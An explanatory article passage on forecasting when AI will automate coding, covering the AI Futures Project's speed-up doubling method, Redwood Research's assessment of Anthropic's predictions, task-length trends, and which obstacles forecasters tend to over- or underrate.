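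In its next update, in mid-2026, AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of an automated coder without multiplying hurdles. The method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers and assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 at the time, a doubling every 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That points to spring 2028. If the true speed-up was only 1.2, the date would be about a year later. Two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of tasks that models can complete, gave similar dates.

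A trend like this includes the effect of every obstacle engineers have met so far, without anyone having to list them, but not of obstacles that haven't appeared yet. Lifland therefore moved his own dates later than the model's, to allow for a shortage of data and for mistakes in the model. The group's forecast also leaves out wars and regulation, because it assumes that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

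Optimists have made wrong forecasts too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* concluded that this had not happened. It gave only about a 6% chance to the company's larger forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and automate most remote work by early 2027. But the trend it relied on underestimated progress. That trend implied that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours, and Todd estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached about 40 hours that spring.

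Counting correct and incorrect predictions before their deadline is unfair to sceptics in one respect. A prediction that something won't happen before 2045 can be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right until 2045, while the reverse is true of a prediction that it will happen by then. So the predictions settled early will mostly count against sceptics, even if they are right about the long run.

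### Which obstacles people misjudge

Sceptics have most often overrated obstacles they inferred from large numbers, such as the number of possible proofs or of synapses in a brain. Of their ten conditions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the lowest odds to the one on running costs, but for desk work it was the first to be met. Researchers also underestimated how quickly models would learn to program. Computers can check code quickly, as they can proofs, so models can easily practise writing it.

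People have tended to underrate obstacles where mistakes are slow or expensive to discover. Self-driving cars took years longer than their developers promised, and robots lag behind for much the same reason. Reliability is another such obstacle. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person 14 hours, but it reached an 80% success rate only at tasks that take about an hour. An employer who can't tell which results are wrong has to check them all.

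Company leaders in particular have underestimated the gap between AI doing tasks and more work getting done. Redwood Research noted that Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster when Claude was probably already writing most of their code. In early 2026 the staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times faster, but Todd cites an outside estimate of 1.6 times, which would make AI progress as a whole only about 1.2 times faster because research also needs computing power. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters suspects that the last thing holding back an automated coder may be whether people can trust its judgement and motives, which isn't one of the ten obstacles.
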